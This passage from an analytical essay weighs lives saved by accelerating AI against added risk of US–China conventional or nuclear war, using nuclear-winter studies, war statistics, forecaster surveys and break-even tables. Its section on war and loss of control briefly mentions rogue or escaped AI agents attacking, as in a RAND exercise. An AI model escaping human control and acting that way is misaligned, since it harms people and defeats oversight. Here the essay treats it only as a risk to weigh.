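The first two describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last describes a war between the United States and Russia. Xia and colleagues count everyone without food as dead. They assume international food trade stops and each country distributes its remaining food to keep as many people alive as possible. They think measures such as wasting less food would help only a little. Their model leaves out the loss of fuel and fertiliser, which would make the famine worse, and some ways farmers could adapt, which would make it milder.

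No row describes a war between the United States and China, but soot spreads globally, so the results apply whichever countries are fighting. China had roughly 600 warheads in 2025 and the United States several thousand. If together they hit cities with about 500 warheads of 100 kilotons, the middle row would be a fair match. A war in which they fired a few dozen at ships, bases and missile silos would produce far less soot and kill far fewer people. An all-out American attack on Chinese cities could produce more soot than the middle row. The match is rough because the amount of soot also depends on which cities burn and how much flammable material they contain.

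Scientists disagree about whether the soot would rise high enough to matter. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war with 100 small weapons and concluded that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to wash it out, so its effect on the global climate would be minor. Robock and other scientists who expect a nuclear winter replied that the simulated target contained too little fuel to represent a dense city.

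Congress asked the National Academies of Sciences to examine the evidence on how nuclear war would affect the climate, and *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate* (Ross 2025) describes scientists as still divided. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) finds the greatest uncertainty in the first and last steps of the estimate, which are how cities burn and what they emit, and how ecosystems and societies respond. The uncertainty also multiplies from step to step. If three steps could each be half or double the best estimate, the final figure could be eight times too high or too low. The committee advised researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the whole range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

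Estimates of direct deaths are therefore more certain than estimates of famine deaths. A humanitarian account could reasonably assume that a large nuclear war between the United States and China would kill 100 to 200 million people directly, and treat a famine that kills ten times as many as a serious possibility.

### Why the largest wars dominate the expected toll

In the 1940s the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson noticed that the sizes of wars follow a power law. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested this on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, he found that the frequency of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^−1.53, so the chance that a war reaches at least x deaths is proportional to x^−0.53, or roughly one over the square root of x.

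Under this rule, a war 100 times larger is only about 11 times rarer (100^0.53 ≈ 11.5), so wars of that size add about nine times as much to the expected toll. If no war could be larger than the Second World War, about 6% of the wars above Clauset's threshold would kill more than a million combatants, and those wars would account for about three quarters of expected battle deaths.

When sizes follow a power law, the average is hard to estimate from a small sample. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, Clauset writes, about 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured a few hundred people at random would probably get the average badly wrong. In the same way, we can learn little about the average war from decades of small wars.

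The average also depends heavily on how large a war can get. If the limit is the size of the Second World War, the fitted curve implies an average of about 300,000 battle deaths for wars above the threshold. If the limit is the present world population of about 8 billion, the average is about 5.6 million. Without a limit, the average is infinite. So the data on ordinary wars, which fit the curve best, do not settle the average.

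The fitted exponent is fairly certain. Its standard error is 0.07, and moving it that far either way makes a war 100 times larger between 8 and 16 times rarer, so larger wars still account for most of the expected deaths. We know much less about whether the curve holds for wars larger than any so far, because only a handful of the 51 wars are very large, and curves with thinner tails, such as the lognormal, fit the same records about as well. The fitted rule also gives a war between Belize and Guatemala the same chance of growing into a world war as one between India and China.

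Nuclear weapons make a war far larger than the Second World War possible, but they also give leaders a strong reason to stop before a war grows that large. Spagat and van Weezel (2018) point out in *On the Decline of War* that we couldn't tell from the data if wars with more than 5 million battle deaths had become extremely rare after 1945, because no later war has come close to that size.

So a humanitarian account should not rely much on the exact exponent. The more robust conclusion is that a count based on a typical war would leave out most of the expected deaths. Preventing ten small wars could save fewer lives than slightly reducing the chance of a huge one.

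### Whether the peace since 1945 is unusual

No great powers have fought each other directly since the Korean War ended in 1953. Some scholars credit nuclear deterrence, trade, democracy or international institutions for this long peace. Others think it may largely be luck.

Clauset tested the second view by simulating histories in which the risk of war never changes. He called a war large if it had more than 26,625 battle deaths, which a quarter of the wars did. Large wars began about every 6.2 years between 1823 and 1939, but only about every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. In 62% of the simulated histories, there was a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the later period, so the long peace would not be unusual if the risk were constant. The period from 1914 to 1939, with ten large wars, was less typical, but about 11% of the simulations contained one like it.

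He estimates that the present pattern would have to continue for about another century before it could be statistically distinguished from chance. His result is also consistent with a real decline in risk, provided it is not too dramatic, because the test is weak. It would need a hundred more years of data to detect that large wars had become half as frequent.

Spagat and van Weezel reached a different result after making three changes to the method. They divided battle deaths by world population, to measure how likely a random person is to die in a war, moved the possible turning point from 1945 to 1950, and included civil wars. With all three, they could reject the claim that nothing had changed. They note that both findings may be true, since wars could be as large as ever in absolute numbers while killing a smaller share of a growing population.

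Absolute numbers matter more for a count of lives, because a death counts the same whether the world has 2 billion people or 8 billion. The chance of a great-power war also matters, but neither test measures it directly, because most of the wars in the data were between smaller states.

### The yearly chance of a great-power war

Great powers have fought each other about twice a century over the past five hundred years, which implies a risk of about 2% a year. At that rate, the 73 years since 1953 without such a war would be somewhat unlikely, but not unlikely enough to rule out the old rate.

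A simple calculation can combine the two views. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the risk is still 2% a year and that it has fallen to 0.4%. The chance of 73 peaceful years is 23% in the first case and 75% in the second. After seeing those years, the person should put the chance that the risk has fallen at about 77%. Weighting the two rates by their new probabilities gives an average risk of about 0.8% a year. Someone more sceptical of the decline at the start would get a higher figure, and the 0.4% is itself a guess.

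Estimates for the largest wars are lower. Clauset puts the chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in the next hundred years at 43%, or about 0.56% a year. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, in the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war* (2019), gives a 13% chance per century of a war whose battle deaths exceed 1% of the world's population, or at least 70 million people. Extending Clauset's curve to a war of that size gives about 23%. The two estimates differ by less than a factor of two, which is about as close as such estimates can get, but both assume that the risk of war has not fallen.

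Forecasters who looked specifically at the United States and China were more worried about the near future. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear policy experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In spring 2024, the median expert saw a 10% chance that fighting between the two countries would kill more than 500 people in a single year before 2030, though a quarter of the experts put the chance at 1.3% or less. The median superforecaster saw a 6% chance. The two medians equal about 1.8% and 1.1% a year. But 500 deaths is half the usual threshold for a war, and a naval clash could reach it without leading to anything worse. Both groups thought an invasion of Taiwan before 2030 considerably more likely than American intelligence agencies' 2026 assessment suggests.

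A range of 0.3% to 2% a year for the chance of a war between great powers would cover most of these views, and just under 1% is a reasonable middle figure. At 0.8% a year, the chance over a decade is about 8%.

### The yearly chance of a nuclear war

Estimates of the chance of nuclear war have to rely on judgement rather than past cases, because only one country has ever used nuclear weapons in war, and its enemy had none. Williams and colleagues asked how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median answer was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters and 10% among 401 members of the public.

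They also collected earlier surveys and converted the answers into yearly rates. The table sets these beside the same conversion of their own results.

| Forecasters and year | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat | 0.68% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack | 2.2% |
| 12 experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity | 0.11% |
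| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity | 0.05% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people | 0.24% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people | 0.05% |

The highest figure is more than forty times the lowest. The figures differ partly because the questions do, since a single bomb would count as an attack but would be very unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity. But in 2024 the experts also gave the same event about five times the probability that the superforecasters did. Superforecasters have the better record on questions that resolve within months, though Williams and colleagues caution that there is little evidence this skill extends to forecasts over decades. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study that compared the two groups partly because the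 size of their disagreement gives some sense of the uncertainty.

Using medians also understates the expected death toll, which depends on the average probability. A few very high forecasts raise the average much more than the median. A quarter of the experts gave 18.5% or more, so their average must be above 6% even if everyone else gave the lowest answer consistent with the published figures.

Experts thought that Russia and NATO were most likely to cause a nuclear catastrophe, and gave the American–Chinese rivalry a median share of between 10% and 15% of the risk. Applying that share to the 5% chance of a catastrophe before 2045 gives about a 0.6% chance that this rivalry causes one, or roughly 0.03% a year.

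If a nuclear war between the two countries killed 150 million people, a 0.03% yearly chance of one would mean 45,000 expected deaths a year. A conventional war that killed a million people, at 0.8% a year, would mean 8,000. The nuclear war is more than twenty times less likely, but it accounts for most of the expected deaths, even without counting deaths from famine. Using the superforecasters' 1% instead of the experts' 5% lowers the nuclear figure to about 9,000, which is close to the figure for conventional war.

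### How much AI changes these chances

The forecasts and historical rates above are for war from any cause, and none isolates the effect of faster AI. Burdette and Demelash gave no number for the risk of a preventive war over AGI. The 17% implied by Delaney's figures is for a standoff over sabotage, which might not lead to war.

Williams and colleagues come closer with a question about AI in nuclear command systems. They asked participants how much the chance of a nuclear catastrophe would fall if the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had agreed on a way to assess the risks of such AI and had stopped using the most dangerous kinds. The median expert estimated 20% and the median superforecaster 7%, while about a fifth of the experts expected no effect. The median estimates were higher for a secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear states, at 25% for experts and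 15% for superforecasters.

If the AI agreement removed all the danger from AI in command systems, the experts' answer would mean that such AI accounts for about a fifth of the risk of nuclear catastrophe. An agreement among five countries would probably remove only part of that danger, so the share could be higher. But the question leaves out other ways AI could lead to war, such as attacks on data centres and the fear of a decisive lead, and it does not separate the use of AI from how fast AI improves.

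The historical record gives sceptics some support. Clauset found that the number and size of wars fitted a constant pattern over two centuries, despite enormous changes in technology and in how armies fight, and he calls this a mystery. Perhaps new technology changes how wars are fought without much changing how often they begin. But his test could easily miss an effect the size of the experts' 20%.

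Any estimate of the effect of speed must therefore come from judgement about particular routes to war. The earlier guess was that speed accounts for at most about one percentage point of a 10% risk of war over Taiwan, or about a tenth of the risk. A tenth of a 0.8% yearly chance of a great-power war is 0.08 percentage points, or one extra war every 1,250 years. For a nuclear war between the United States and China, a tenth of a 0.03% yearly chance is one extra war every 33,000 years or so. Someone who expects leaders to panic at the first sign of self-improving AI would use a much larger share for the few years when that seems near, and someone who thinks a short race is safer than a long one would use a negative share.

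## Weighing war deaths against lives saved by faster AI

A higher chance of war and an earlier cure can both be measured in expected lives and compared. The most developed recent argument that delaying AI leads to deaths includes only the cures.

### How arguments for speed treat war

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the humanitarian case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year. If superintelligence kept everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, the average person could expect to live another 1,400 years instead of 40. Counting only people alive now, launching it would raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. More elaborate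 versions of the argument, in which safety research reduces the danger over time, often favour moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

Bostrom hopes that superintelligence would help governments avoid war. He also worries that systems just short of AGI could raise the stakes between rival states and "trigger major war", which he takes as a reason to keep any wait at that stage short. He warns that an agreement to pause could lead to conflict if some countries accused others of cheating. All three points favour speed, but his model has no term for the possibility that hurrying towards AGI makes war more likely. He says, however, that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

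Anthropic's Dario Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, but he still wants companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) opens with a list of risks: losing control of AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. The list does not include war between states. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) recalls suggesting in an earlier essay that powerful AI could contribute to global peace.

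Some writers base the case for speed on medicine alone. Townhall's *If Whoever Wins AI Wins* (2026), an opinion article on an American conservative site, argues that a slowdown could harm patients through missed insights and late diagnoses. It notes that American regulators had authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI by June 2026. Most of its examples are specialised tools that China's military has little reason to fear, such as software that recognises heart attacks.

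Other people assume that speed makes their country safer. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that rushing to regulate would mean losing the race to China, which he called a threat to every American, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. Leopold Aschenbrenner made an academic version of the argument in a 2020 paper. By Bostrom's summary, the paper argued that humanity is in a "time of perils", able to build doomsday weapons but not yet rich enough to spend much on protection. Faster growth could shorten that time and improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it raised the danger in the near term. Like Sarah Kreps's case for a short wait, this argument depends on the world being safer afterwards.

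### A formula for net lives

A single line can hold the whole account:

Net lives from one year's acceleration = B − Σ(Δp × D) − L

B is the number of lives saved by getting the benefits of AI a year earlier. For each kind of war, Δp is how much the acceleration changes its probability, and D is the number of people it would kill. Σ sums the results over all kinds of war. L is the expected loss of benefits if a war stops or delays AI progress. If acceleration makes a war less likely, Δp is negative and that war's term adds lives to the total.

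B depends on how many lives AI saves each year once its benefits have spread, however long that takes. New medicines spread slowly, so having them a year earlier may save few lives in the first year, but the extra lives saved in later years also count. Suppose AI would save nobody next year, 1 million people the year after, 3 million the year after that, and 5 million every year from then on. If all of this happened a year sooner, AI would save an extra 1 million lives next year, 2 million in each of the two years after that, and none from then on. The total is 5 million, the same number AI saves each year once its benefits have spread.

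The sum also includes only the lives that AI would save and other research would not. If ordinary medicine would have found the same cure a few years later, the sum includes only the lives saved in those years.

Nobody knows B, so the calculations below use 1, 5 and 20 million, which are about 2%, 8% and 32% of the 62 million deaths each year. AI would reach the middle value by preventing half of the roughly 10 million cancer deaths each year. The highest would require preventing nearly a third of all deaths, including those from old age. B can hardly be more than 62 million, even if AI ended death altogether.

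Bostrom's model implies about 200 million deaths a year in a world of 8 billion, because it assumes that one person in 40 dies each year to give people an average of 40 more years. The real rate is less than a third of that, because most people are young. The difference matters for short delays. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe at launch is 5% now and safety work cuts it by a fifth each year. Under Bostrom's formula, it is best to launch immediately, but with the real death rate it is best to wait about two years.

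Two disagreements about AI policy affect B more than any medical forecast. One is how much of the benefit requires more powerful AI. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that today's models could transform medicine even if companies stopped building stronger ones tomorrow. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) reports an estimate that leading developers spend less than 40% of their computing power on running their systems for users. It proposes that they raise that share to at least 75% and aim for a cure for cancer. If existing models could deliver half the benefits, developing stronger models faster would bring forward only the other half, and B would fall by half.

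The other disagreement is whether a short delay would stay short. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on heavy investment and investment depends on momentum, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter". In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026), who studies AI risk, thinks people would not forget about something so valuable. She considers the danger of never restarting low, and says that stopping too much matters far less than stopping too little.

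For example, if a one-year pause had a 20% chance of turning into a 20-year winter, the expected delay would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8 years, and the expected loss would be nearly five times B. With a 1% chance, the expected delay would be about 1.2 years.

### The break-even table

The break-even probability is the rise in the chance of war at which expected war deaths equal the lives that acceleration saves. If we leave L aside for now, it is B divided by D. The table gives it in percentage points.

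| Deaths in the war | B = 1 million | B = 5 million | B = 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | Never | Never | Never |
| 100 million | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 5 billion | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Even if acceleration made a war that killed 500,000 people certain, the lives saved would outnumber the war deaths, because the smallest B is twice that number. The war games of an invasion of Taiwan pointed to far fewer military deaths, so someone who worried only about a short conventional war would have little reason, on this count alone, to slow down.

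A large nuclear war between the United States and China might directly kill roughly 100 million people. If B, the number of lives saved by acceleration, is 1 million, raising the chance of such a war by one percentage point would cancel the gain. If B is 20 million, acceleration would have to raise the chance by 20 points, say from 2% to 22%, and very few people think that speeding up AI by one year could do that. The middle case, a rise of 5 points, is closer to what experts worry about. Their median estimate is a 5% chance that nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people before 2045, counting every country and every cause, so that rise would double it.

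Five billion deaths is close to the toll of the worst famine that Xia and colleagues modelled. At that toll, a rise of one in 5,000 in the risk of war cancels a B of 1 million, and a rise of one in 250 cancels even the largest value of B. Whether speed looks worthwhile can therefore depend on something unrelated to AI, namely whether soot from burning cities would rise high enough to block the sun.

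Adding L changes the top row. If a war delays AI's benefits by five years, as a war that destroyed Taiwan's chip industry might, the lives lost per war rise from D to D + 5B, and the break-even probability becomes B/(D + 5B). For a war that kills 500,000, that is about 18 points if B is 1 million and 20 points if B is 20 million. For a war that kills 100 million, the break-even probability falls from 20 points to 10 when B is 20 million.

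If AI would save 5 million lives a year, a war over Taiwan that interrupted this for five years would lead to 25 million deaths that AI could have prevented, many times more than the fighting would kill in a short conventional war. So the more valuable AI is, the more its supporters should want to prevent that war. Five years may be an overestimate, since existing data centres would keep running and a frightened government might spend far more on AI during a war.

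The earlier guesses about the effect of speed fall well below most of these thresholds. Suppose ten years of hurrying bring the benefits of AI two years sooner. If speed accounts for a tenth of the risk, it adds about 0.8 percentage points to the chance of a great-power war that kills a million people, and 0.03 points to the chance of an American–Chinese nuclear war that kills 150 million. The expected toll is 8,000 plus 45,000 deaths, against a gain of 2 to 40 million lives. If the nuclear war also caused a famine that killed 2.5 billion people, the expected toll would rise by about 750,000, more than a third of the smallest gain. If panic made the nuclear war one percentage point more likely, the same famine would add 25 million expected deaths, and only the highest value of B would give a larger gain.

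### If speed makes war less likely

Speed might also shorten a dangerous period. For the war that kills 100 million people, the next table shows net lives saved, in millions, if accelerating AI by a year raises or lowers the chance of that war by one percentage point.

| Effect on the chance of war | B = 1 million | B = 5 million | B = 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by one point | 0 | 4 | 19 |
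| No effect | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Falls by one point | 2 | 6 | 21 |

If acceleration lowers the chance of war, there is no break-even probability, because it saves lives both by bringing AI's benefits sooner and by preventing war deaths. Whether acceleration raises or lowers that chance makes little difference to someone who expects AI to save 20 million lives a year. But for someone who expects a million, speed has no net benefit if it raises the chance, and twice the benefit it seemed to have if it lowers it.

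The crash effort in the earlier model cut the wait from ten years to four. It lowered the total risk of war by about 1.8 percentage points if the yearly risk doubled, and raised it by about the same amount if the yearly risk tripled. If the war would kill 100 million people, each year gained would therefore avert about 300,000 expected deaths in the first case and add about 300,000 in the second, a change in risk of 0.3 points per year gained.

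A low risk of war can rise by much more than it can fall, so the possibility that acceleration raises the risk may outweigh the possibility that it lowers it, even if both are equally likely. If the chance of a nuclear war between the two countries is 0.6% over twenty years, acceleration can lower it by at most 0.6 percentage points, but a panic could raise it by several. With an even chance that acceleration lowers the risk by 0.3 points or raises it by 3, the average effect is a rise of 1.35 points.

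### Acting on a probability nobody can measure

Leaving Δp out of policy decisions because it is so uncertain has the same effect as setting it to zero, which is also a guess. Researchers are similarly uncertain about other dangers of AI and mostly use numbers anyway. Bostrom runs his model for chances of catastrophe between 1% and 99%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two rival states deciding whether to pause, takes a 15% chance of catastrophe from surveys of experts, though the experts' estimates may have no better foundation than anyone else's.

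A break-even probability makes the problem easier, because a government needs to know only whether Δp is above or below it. If B is 20 million and the war would kill 100 million, the threshold is 20 percentage points, and a government can be very unsure about Δp and still know what to do. If B is 1 million and the war would kill 5 billion, the threshold is 0.02 points. Nobody can tell a rise of 0.01 points from one of 0.04, so the calculation can't guide the decision in that case.

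Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of humanity rolling dice with a set probability of disaster, because he thinks the dangers of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. The risk of war depends on choices too. A government that opens a reliable channel to its rival and moves its data centres out of easy reach before accelerating may face a Δp of half a percentage point, where a careless one would face two. For a war that kills 100 million people, the difference is 1.5 million expected deaths, and the precautions need not delay any medicines. But a government could abuse this reasoning by accelerating now and promising to take the precautions later.

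### Small chances of enormous losses

Raising the chance of a war that kills 5 billion people by 0.003 percentage points adds 150,000 expected deaths. Many people find it absurd to give an added chance of three in 100,000 the same weight as 150,000 certain deaths. They also worry that anyone could make any policy look wrong by imagining a large enough disaster. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom has criticised Bostrom's similar claim, made in 2013, that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times a million lives. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom repeats his earlier unease about politicians taking such reasoning literally.

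People who accept the arithmetic reply that small risks add up. If governments ignored the added risk each time a decision raised the chance of nuclear war by 0.003 percentage points, a hundred such decisions would raise it by 0.3 points. Nuclear war is also plausible, since the weapons and the plans for using them exist. The uncertain part of the estimate is how much of the risk depends on the speed of AI development.

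A middle position is to count the huge loss only to the extent that there is better reason to expect speed to raise the risk than to lower it. If there is a 60% chance that acceleration adds 0.003 points to the risk and a 40% chance that it subtracts the same amount, the expected toll falls from 150,000 to 30,000.

How bad a nuclear war would be compared with extinction depends on whether future generations count. According to the forum post *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, people who want delay often treat the harm to patients today as negligible beside the loss of every future generation if AI wiped out humanity. A nuclear war would probably leave billions of survivors, so on that view it matters far less than extinction unless civilisation failed to recover. Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only people alive now, which makes a war that kills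 5 billion nearly as bad as extinction. Haggstrom criticises this restriction because many people care about those who come after them.

### Deaths from a rival's attack

Suppose that the United States accelerates AI development, China bombs an American laboratory, and the war that follows kills a million people. An American official could say that China is responsible for those deaths because it chose to attack. On this view, a government is responsible for its own actions but not for what others freely choose to do in response. There is also a practical reason to agree, because if a government always gave in when a rival threatened violence, rivals would learn to threaten more of it.

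The opposite view is that a government choosing a policy should consider everything it can foresee, including how others will react. A driver who expects a drunk to run a red light should brake, even though the drunk would be to blame for a crash.

The humanitarian case for speed cannot easily hold that officials answer only for people they kill directly, because it depends on counting deaths that officials fail to prevent. If an official who slows AI down must answer for cancer deaths that faster AI would have prevented, an official who accelerates must answer for foreseeable deaths from Chinese missiles. If only direct killing counts, we must leave out the deaths from delay as well as the deaths from war.

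A government can therefore include the deaths in its forecast and still blame the attacker. It can also account for the incentive to make threats by considering how its policy would affect the number of threats over many years. That incentive might justify accepting a somewhat higher risk than the formula allows for a single decision, but it doesn't justify counting the risk as zero. Nor does it apply to wars that start by accident, such as one over an escaped AI agent, because nobody made a threat.

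### Deaths or years of life

Counting years of life can give a different result from counting deaths, because medicine mostly saves older people while wars kill many young ones. If AI saved 5 million people a year and gave each of them ten more years, it would add 50 million years of life annually. A war that killed 100 million people with an average of 40 years left would destroy 4 billion years of life. The break-even probability is then 1.25 percentage points, compared with 5 when each death counts equally.

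Bostrom's 1,400-year lifespans don't reverse this if superintelligence was coming anyway. The 5 million people who lived just long enough to reach it would gain about 1,400 years each, or 7 billion years in total. But the 100 million people killed in the war would have reached it too, so they would lose 140 billion years. The break-even probability is 5 points again, because longer lifespans increase the losses from delay and from war by the same factor.

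Some philosophers think extra years matter less after a full life of about seventy years. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and accepts that it would favour a slower path, because the old would gain less and the young would have more to lose. He rejects it, partly because he thinks illness and loneliness explain much of why late years seem less valuable today. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it is little help in weighing those lives against a 20-year-old conscript's.

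### Who bears the risk

Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore strengthen the case for speed. But war would distribute the losses differently. People in Taiwan would be among the first to die in a war over their island, whatever they thought of the AI race, and a nuclear famine would kill people in poor countries that import food. Those countries might also be the last to receive new medicines. Bostrom notes that citizens of the country that leads in AI might benefit more than others, but he does not examine that question in his paper.

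Suppose half of the 5 million lives saved each year were in rich countries, and a famine caused by war would kill 2 billion people, nine-tenths of them in poor countries. The break-even increase in the probability of war would be 1.25 percentage points for rich countries (2.5 million divided by 200 million) and about 0.14 points for poor ones (2.5 million divided by 1.8 billion). If acceleration raised the probability by half a point, it would on balance save lives in the rich countries that decided to accelerate and cost lives in the poor ones.

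Haggstrom thinks that risks on this scale require informed consent. He doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He discusses extinction rather than war, but his argument applies to any risk that a few governments impose on everyone else. Defenders of speed can answer that cancer patients never consented to a delay either. Polls provide limited evidence about whether people would consent to the risk of war. According to 80,000 Hours, about two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but Americans are a small part of the world, and their views on pace don't show what they think about that risk.

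### War and loss of control

Many people who fear war over AI also fear that humans will lose control of it, and a careless account can count the same deaths under both risks. Published estimates differ in what they cover. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, so war between states has to be counted separately. Scher and colleagues report that Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-wide disaster at between 10% and 25%. A world war could be such a disaster, so adding a war term to his estimate would count some of the same deaths twice.

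The safest way to count expected deaths is to divide the future into four cases that cannot overlap: war without loss of control, loss of control without war, both, and neither. Suppose the chance of a terrible war is 2%, the chance of losing control is 3%, and the chance of both is 1%. Adding the first two figures gives 5%, but the chance of at least one disaster is 4%, because the sum counts the case with both twice. If either disaster would kill 5 billion people, using the sum overstates expected deaths by 50 million.

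It is quite plausible that some deaths would result from both war and loss of control. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, rogue AI agents attacked and the American players had to decide whether China was responsible. If the players had started a war with China, the war's dead could have been counted under either category. Either works for a total, as long as each death is counted once. For choosing a remedy, it is more useful to ask which measures would have prevented the deaths. In this case, better containment or a working channel to Beijing might have been enough on its own.

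War can also raise or lower the chance of losing control of AI. Generals under pressure might hand more decisions to AI they don't understand. But a war that halted AI development would postpone the danger, so L would include a benefit as well as a loss. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses a 75% chance of catastrophe from fast development, taken from an example by the AI Futures Project. Someone who expects a risk that high would count the halt as a gain, although they would hardly choose a war to bring it about.

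### Four ways to include war risk

An example, again with invented numbers, shows how the choice of method affects the answer. A crash programme would bring AI's benefits a year earlier and save 5 million lives. The feared war would kill 100 million people. There is a 45% chance that speed calms tensions and lowers the risk of war by 0.1 percentage points, a 50% chance that it slightly alarms the rival and raises the risk by 0.1 points, and a 5% chance that the rival panics and the risk rises by 10 points. On average, the risk rises by about 0.5 points.

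| Method | Answer |
|---|---|
| Leave war out | Go ahead and save 5 million lives |
| Expected deaths | Go ahead and save about 4.5 million lives |
| A ceiling of 0.1 points on the added risk of war | Do not go ahead |
| A range of scenarios | Gain 5.1 million or 4.9 million lives if the rival does not panic, and lose 5 million if it does |

Leaving war out of the count gives nearly the right answer here, and it is reasonable for policies that no rival would notice or mind, such as paying hospitals to use existing diagnostic software. It is misleading for policies that a rival would fear, which are mostly those that make the most powerful AI arrive sooner. It also hides the possibility that speed reduces the risk of war, so it can be unfair to accelerationists as well as to their critics.

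Calculating expected deaths uses all the information and allows a direct comparison with B. But the average of 0.5 points describes none of the three possible reactions. Almost all of it comes from the 5% chance of panic, the least certain figure in the example. If that chance were 50%, acceleration would cause slightly more deaths than it prevented. The method misleads most when a reader takes the 4.5 million figure for a measurement.

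A ceiling on the risk of war lets a government reject a policy that is too dangerous without agreeing on its exact benefits, and is harder to argue around than a long calculation. But the choice of limit can be close to arbitrary. On the related question of how much extinction risk to accept from AI, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) derives a limit of 0.28% for a one-off risk at the moment AI takes over. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that gambles of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity, and Bostrom's simplest model allows up to 97%. These results differ because the models put different values on future people, longer lives and economic growth, and the same disagreements would affect any ceiling on war.

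A risk ceiling also needs to specify the period it covers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows that a monthly hazard of 0.01, or roughly a 1% chance each month, becomes an 11% chance over a year. A limit that sounds strict can therefore allow a lot of risk if it applies anew each month, or separately to each of ten governments. If the ceiling isn't applied to delay as well, a government that refuses any policy adding 0.1 points of risk may choose a delay that adds 0.3 points by prolonging a tense period.

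A range of scenarios shows that the programme's value depends on how the rival reacts, which draws attention to measures that make panic less likely. It can also support a plan that changes with events. Bostrom similarly concludes that once safety tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, a developer does better with a rule for responding to the results than with a fixed launch date. A government could likewise accelerate while its rival stayed calm and slow down if the rival put its forces on alert, provided that the signs came early enough and that leaders in a race were willing to act on them.

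Scenarios mislead when readers treat them as equally likely, or when whoever chooses them includes only those that support their case. For example, an accelerationist could present only the two calm reactions, or a pessimist only the panic, without making an arithmetic error.
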